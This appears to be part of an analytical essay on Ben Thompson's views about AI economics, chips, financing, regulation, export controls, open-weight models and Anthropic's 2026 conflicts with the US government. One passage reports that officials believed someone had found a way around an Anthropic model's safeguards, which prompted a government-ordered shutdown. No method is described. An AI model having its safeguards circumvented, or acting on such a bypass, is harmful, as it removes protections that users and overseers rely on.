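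Collison raised the objection that people find very accurate ad targeting creepy. Thompson called this "a made-up concern" and pointed out that people who are offered a paid version of Facebook would rather see the ads. That is decent evidence about Facebook, but people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't post on Facebook, and his plan for Google depends on using what they say. Collison also doubted that someone looking for an answer would notice a banner, and Thompson agreed that this was a huge concern.

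Thompson himself raised another difficulty, which is that advertising would matter much less if agents researched every purchase and bought the best product. He hadn't resolved this in January. By 30 November he was arguing that the point of shopping by agent is to have a partner that solves problems and fills the cart, rather than the purchase itself, and that this is a big opportunity for Meta. His new disclosure matters on this subject because Stripe, now his sponsor, has a shopping partnership with OpenAI.

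### Chips

Thompson argues that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, determines how fast everyone else can expand. He calls this "the TSMC Brake". A chip factory costs billions before it makes anything, and almost all of its running cost is depreciation, the gradual writing-off of that initial spending. If demand falls short, the cost remains and the spare capacity pushes prices down for years. The three memory makers build anyway because each fears the other two. TSMC has no such rival, so it can be cautious, and its customers bear the risk of losing sales because they can't get enough chips.

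By Thompson's account, TSMC cut its investment two years in a row after ChatGPT appeared. It then spent $41 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $60 billion in 2026, which he thought was still too little to prevent a massive shortage around 2029. Collison asked why customers don't just pay for the factories. Thompson said they might have to, but that helping a competitor get established would be cheaper in the long run.

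Chip shortages arrived well before 2029. In August 2026 he wrote that a lack of chips, rather than memory, was holding back Apple's earnings. That supports his diagnosis, though TSMC's large increase in spending could still make the 2029 forecast wrong. He also predicted on the August podcast that a large technology company would soon announce a major deal with Intel, because the shortage had finally made working with Intel worth the trouble.

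### Money

By then Thompson thought money was a more urgent problem than chips or electricity. Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business*, published on 11 August 2026, opens with Jay Cooke, a banker who agreed in 1870 to finance the Northern Pacific Railway in return for a 12 percent commission on every bond, plus railway stock. Other financiers wouldn't buy the bonds, so he sold them to the public with 1,500 salesmen and the help of 1,300 newspapers that he funded. In September 1873 he ran out of buyers. His bank failed and set off the Panic of 1873, with railway bankruptcies across the country and years of depression, though the Northern Pacific was eventually built.

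Thompson saw the AI companies moving through the same kinds of funding. They first paid for data centers out of their own cash flow. Then Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon borrowed $108 billion in 2025 and another $194 billion by early July 2026. In June, Google said it would raise $85 billion by selling shares. Finally, Nvidia announced a plan with Apollo, BlackRock and other investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for its customers, and Thompson expected some of that money to come from pension funds and insurers. This last step bothered him most, because shareholders know they are taking a risk and can see its price every day, while pension funds are looking for safety. He doesn't doubt that AI will eventually pay off, but he worries that the companies' bills will come due before the revenue arrives.

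Kedrosky (2026), in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, also thinks that perhaps only the railroads compare to the AI boom, because credit, government, real estate and technology are all driving it at once. Albergotti (2026), however, argues in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* that money won't be what finally derails AI.

Investors have kept paying so far. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share offering, the largest in history, after reporting a net loss of $104 billion in nine months. That suggests the money had not yet run out, although Thompson would also expect an industry that can't pay its own way to sell shares to the public.

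Warren and Gildea (2026) give the best figures on his question of timing in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*. They find that three in four booms requiring a physical buildout ended in a bust, but that the busts came from building ahead of paying customers, which AI hasn't yet done. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service, but would have to grow by 64 percent a year to cover those already committed for the next two years.

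## What does he argue about AI safety and AI policy?

Thompson usually judges an AI policy by who profits from it and how everyone else will react. In 2023, this led him to oppose government control over AI. By 2026, he was arguing that the US government would never let a private company have final control over the most powerful models, and at least one regular reader accused him of abandoning his principles.

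### The 2023 executive order

President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety at the end of October 2023. Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, published on 1 November, compares the administration to Bill Gates. In 2007 the journalist Walt Mossberg asked Gates and Steve Jobs what a pocket device would do in five years. Gates predicted it would replace the camera, wallet and navigation device, but people would still need something bigger for real work. Jobs said he didn't know, because five years earlier he wouldn't have expected maps on a phone. Thompson thought officials knew just as little about what people would invent with AI, so they should step in afterward, "like an editor". He added that people could already learn to build a bomb from the internet, and that the order barely mentioned AI's benefits.

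He also thought the order would protect the companies already ahead. As he described it, a model could exceed the order's size limits only if its maker registered and won approval, which large companies do best. The order actually required makers of such models to report to the government, not to get its approval. Earlier that year the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Gregory Allen, whom Thompson interviewed about chip controls, told him the statement's effect on Washington was hard to overstate. Thompson counted 81 signatories from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic and seven from Microsoft, but none from Apple or Amazon and only two junior employees from Meta. On what he called an "ultra-cynical" reading, the early winners, who weren't worried enough to stop work, were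 raising the alarm because regulation locks in incumbents.

The signature count is weak evidence. Thompson attributed OpenAI's signatures to its lead and Google's to its slowness in releasing products, and he could have explained almost any pattern this way. The signatures could also reflect the fact that the companies training the most advanced models employ the most people with reason to think about where those models are heading.

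Thompson fully endorsed the conclusion of Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Windows at Microsoft, who called Biden's executive order on AI "premature and pessimistic" in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. Sinofsky wrote that people who believed AI was dangerous should go through the legislature. In 2026, the Trump administration moved to regulate AI models. The blogger Matt Birchler responded in Birchtree's *The Trump admin suddenly wants to regulate AI models* by quoting Thompson's attack on the order with Biden's name removed, then revealing its date. He wondered whether Thompson would be as hard on Trump.

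### Data centers and the midterms

By then Thompson had a different worry, that voters would stop AI by blocking new data centers. In an Update from May 2026, quoted in Birchtree's *I said I'd destroy humanity and take their jobs*, he noted that local governments used to compete for data centers when the centers served the ordinary internet, and concluded that people were really objecting to AI. He saw no point in correcting their mistakes about data centers, because misinformation takes hold among people who already want to believe it. Stratechery's *The Data Center Veto* (2026) summarizes his remedy as "simply paying them off".

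Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. In *AI on the Ballot*, Thompson (2026) wrote that while watching a lot of baseball that fall, he saw more campaign ads about data centers than about anything else. In Wisconsin, each party accused the other of supporting data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising a moratorium on building them, though her Republican opponent had already stopped issuing new permits in September.

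Thompson compared this with globalization. When American companies moved factories to China, the towns that lost them had no say. Data centers need local permission, which gives people a say over AI that they didn't have over globalization. He argued that opposition to data centers had become the main constraint on AI, after shortages of computing and memory and a near-shortage of power, and he asked what would follow if the opposition proved permanent.

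Other writers drew larger conclusions from the vote. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) saw a mandate for Democrats to rein in the frontier labs as well as the data centers. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026), a critic of the industry, wanted the vote to be only the beginning. He counted 41 local measures on data centers, 40 of which went against the centers.

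Those measures support Thompson's narrower reading better, because they were about buildings, not rules for models, and because Republicans ran against data centers too. But they make his remedy look doubtful. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, which a developer can't easily overcome with money.

### Chips, chipmaking machines and Taiwan

Thompson's position on US chip export controls hardened within six weeks. These rules limit which AI chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell abroad. When the Biden administration announced new limits in mid-January 2025, he thought the motivation made sense but worried about the precedent and the side effects.

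Two weeks later he published "DeepSeek FAQ". The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which US export controls had allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Thompson explained that DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips, which nobody who could buy H100s would have bothered to do. He concluded that the controls seemed to have caused DeepSeek's innovations, which would also help Huawei's chips. He still accepted the basic case for the controls, that know-how crosses borders but chips are physical objects, and said the US was justified in keeping chips from China. But he objected that America was trying to win through "the denial of innovation in the past".

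On 25 February, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, he proposed ending the chip ban. He argued that a war over Taiwan would destroy TSMC's most advanced factories, so China has a strong reason not to attack as long as it needs TSMC's chips. US restrictions since 2018 had weakened that reason by pushing China toward its own manufacturer, SMIC. Meanwhile, the American AI industry had come to depend completely on TSMC. As a result, an invasion would now hurt China less than before and the US more.

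Thompson therefore wanted to let Huawei manufacture at TSMC again and let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips. SMIC would lose business and feel less urgency to improve, and Chinese developers would stay with Nvidia's software instead of building up a rival's. He would also close the loopholes in the ban on chipmaking machines, because SMIC's best production relied almost entirely on Western equipment. The plan needs both measures because China could go on building its own factories if the US only sold chips, and would have no stake in keeping TSMC intact if the US only blocked the machines.

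He also thought that holding back Chinese AI might be dangerous if it worked. In his view, China can wait on Taiwan because its relative strength grows every year, but if the US were about to gain a military advantage from AI that China couldn't match, Beijing would have reason to move against Taiwan sooner. In the meantime, under his plan, Washington would subsidize factories for older kinds of chips and steer orders to Intel, so that the US would eventually depend less on Taiwan. Thompson, who had lived in Taipei off and on for over two decades, admitted that some of his ideas were against his principles or "downright dangerous", and that the plan would "unleash China in terms of AI".

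Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for stricter enforcement a month earlier in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025). He denied that V3 was a unique breakthrough or that it changed the economics of AI. He was more concerned that millions of chips might help China take a commanding lead in everything, not only AI. If China couldn't get them, he predicted, only the US and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. They might then keep their lead, because AI can help build better AI.

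Thompson thinks the lasting lead that Amodei hopes for could provoke an attack on Taiwan. They disagree less about how powerful AI will become than about what Beijing would do as it fell behind, and neither has much evidence about how Beijing would react. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* gives a good reason for caution about DeepSeek, because real restrictions began only in October 2023 and the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. DeepSeek's success was therefore better evidence of a loophole in the earlier controls than of what strict controls would do.

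Thompson returned to the subject when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026. The public reason was Huang's affairs, one of them with an executive of Megaspeed, a company accused of getting Nvidia chips into China. In *Obituaries*, Thompson (2026) thought the deeper cause was that the government had come to see Nvidia as a defense contractor and Huang never adjusted. When the first controls arrived in 2022, Nvidia immediately released a chip for China with a third of its connections disabled. Thompson wrote that it had done the bare minimum to obey the letter of the law, "never the spirit". This view of Nvidia is harsher than the one he took in 2025, but it is consistent with thinking the ban a mistake.

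In *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and its risks, goes much further. He argues that by getting chips to China, Nvidia forced American AI companies to move "faster and harder" and made sane AI policy more difficult. Thompson gives no weight to these effects in his 2025 plan. On the other side, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, points out that Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers was legal, under a system Washington had chosen. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to require licenses for data centers in Malaysia and four other countries.

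Smuggling makes all of this evidence harder to interpret. Patel and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If so, China never faced the shortage that Amodei wanted, or the one that Thompson thought was driving it to do without TSMC.

Nvidia reinstated Huang after 11 days, under pressure from investors and from President Trump, who said "we have to protect our geniuses" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia’s ‘great man theory’ is flawed*, 2026). Trump's support for Huang weakens Thompson's explanation of the fall, since Trump was the most powerful person in the government. On 24 November Thompson called the return an exception to managerial oversight, and predicted that others would get one too in the age of AI.

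### Open-weight models

Thompson has been steadier in his support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. In "DeepSeek FAQ" he called OpenAI's reasoning arrogant and, above all, futile, because six years later anyone could download a far better model. He blamed OpenAI's warnings for Biden's executive order, which he called the company's "greatest crime". A month later he wrote that companies had no real excuse to keep a model closed if it was no better than DeepSeek's, since safety concerns are "moot" when people can run DeepSeek instead.

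That argument works for models that are already behind, but not for a new model that is ahead of everything freely available. Once a company releases such a model's weights, nobody can take them back. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could get a closed model switched off within hours.

In June 2026 Thompson also accepted as "legitimate" the argument that AI labs may never recover their research costs, because open models, mostly Chinese, copy their work and become good enough. He is still enthusiastic about open models, though. When Amazon announced its plans for AI agents in December, Stratechery's summary called it "even better" that they came with a new open-weight model.

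### Anthropic and the US government

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, put its Claude models to "any lawful use". The company objected to their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The department threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label historically meant for foreign companies, and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry.

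Thompson's response of 2 March, *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), started from Amodei's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. If the comparison is right, Thompson argued, no government could let a private company decide how to use such power, especially one with an unelected chief executive. Law itself, he argued, depends on someone being able to enforce it. He concluded that either Anthropic could accept a subservient position and leave these decisions to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson considered Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable", according to *Department of Defense/War*, Stratechery's list of posts on the department. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), he said he was describing how power works, not endorsing the department's conduct. He also criticized the administration's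 approach to digital surveillance.

Even Gruber, his podcast partner, objected, quoting the two options and replying that "it's Congress that is absent" from all of this. Birchler developed the point in the fullest reply, Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?* He argued that Congress had passed no law on military AI, so "any lawful use" meant nearly anything, and the department was relying on executive power alone. Birchler also thought Thompson had reversed himself. Thompson had been outraged when Biden's staff flagged posts to Twitter that they thought broke its rules, but now he wanted a company to rewrite its rules on the government's orders. And Birchler didn't accept that the essay was only descriptive, because Thompson ends it by saying that Anthropic "needs to align itself with that reality".

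Birchler is right about that last line, which is plainly advice. The objection about Congress is even stronger, because in 2023 Thompson had endorsed an essay telling people worried about AI to go through the legislature. Birchler's complaint that nobody has shown AI to be as important as nuclear weapons is weaker, because Thompson took the comparison from Amodei and was asking what followed from it. But Thompson conceded that current models were "obviously not yet" a rival to the US military, so he was using a possible future to settle a present contract dispute. He had criticized Biden's officials for much the same thing. Within days he also softened his position and wrote about the importance of a compromise, which his two options had left no room for.

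The conflict resumed in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more restricted Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Stratechery called it very capable on 10 June but said it set "some troubling new precedents". Two days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, so the company had to disable both models for everyone. Officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

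In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) argued that people who said Mythos wasn't powerful enough to justify the order were missing the point, because the next model would be, or the one after that. He asked why a company that feared its own model would release it, and why it would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. His answer was that the labs lose billions unless they stay ahead and win customers of their own. In his view, Anthropic does what any company in its position would do, but because it believes in its own commitment to safety, it feels free to do so aggressively and even to defy the government. This argument is more interesting than the usual charge that the warnings are marketing, because it doesn't assume that anyone at Anthropic is insincere. But it is hard to disprove, since almost anything the company does could count as evidence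 for it.

On the same day, Mike Masnick of the site Techdirt attacked the Silicon Valley investors who had warned that Biden would shut down powerful models and were now cheering Trump for doing it. Thompson didn't cheer the shutdown or repeat his 2023 warning about arrogant officials.

### Catastrophic risk and security

Thompson seldom discusses whether AI could cause a catastrophe by itself. In 2023 he wrote of "imagined harms". His most direct answer is a short passage in "DeepSeek FAQ", which he wrote as answers to his own questions. He says there that AI seems close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that models have begun to train other models. When he asks himself whether he worries about doom, he says he understands the concern but that "there is no stopping this train". He would rather have many AIs than "an unaccountable board ruling all of us".

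Many AIs might prevent one company from controlling everything, but they wouldn't be any safer individually, and more people would have the chance to misuse one. Thompson's preference for many AIs is also hard to reconcile with his view of Anthropic. If no government can tolerate a private company with decisive power over AI, it is hard to see why a government would tolerate the same power in files that anyone can download.

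Safety writers such as Mowshowitz start by asking how hard the technical problems are. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the company's bold stands and finds its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. His verdict on Anthropic depends on the difficulty of those problems. If they go well beyond what its methods can solve, he writes, things look "rather grim for everyone". Thompson's essays on Anthropic explain why the company and the government behave as they do, and his explanation depends little on how hard the technical problems are.

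He is more concrete about computer security, which affects his own site. In October 2026 news broke of a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and much of the web, that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In *The End of the Internet*, Thompson (2026) recalled that he set up WordPress by hand in 2003 with no idea what he was doing, and was perfectly safe. Now a company owned by Automattic, his old employer, runs the software for him, and it had fixed the flaw on Stratechery before the news became public. He thinks it would be crazy for anyone to run WordPress any other way, and that the internet on which anybody could run a server is over. He regrets this, though he expects the future to be brighter than it looks. The change also means that independent publishers like him will depend on a few large companies that hear about such flaws first.
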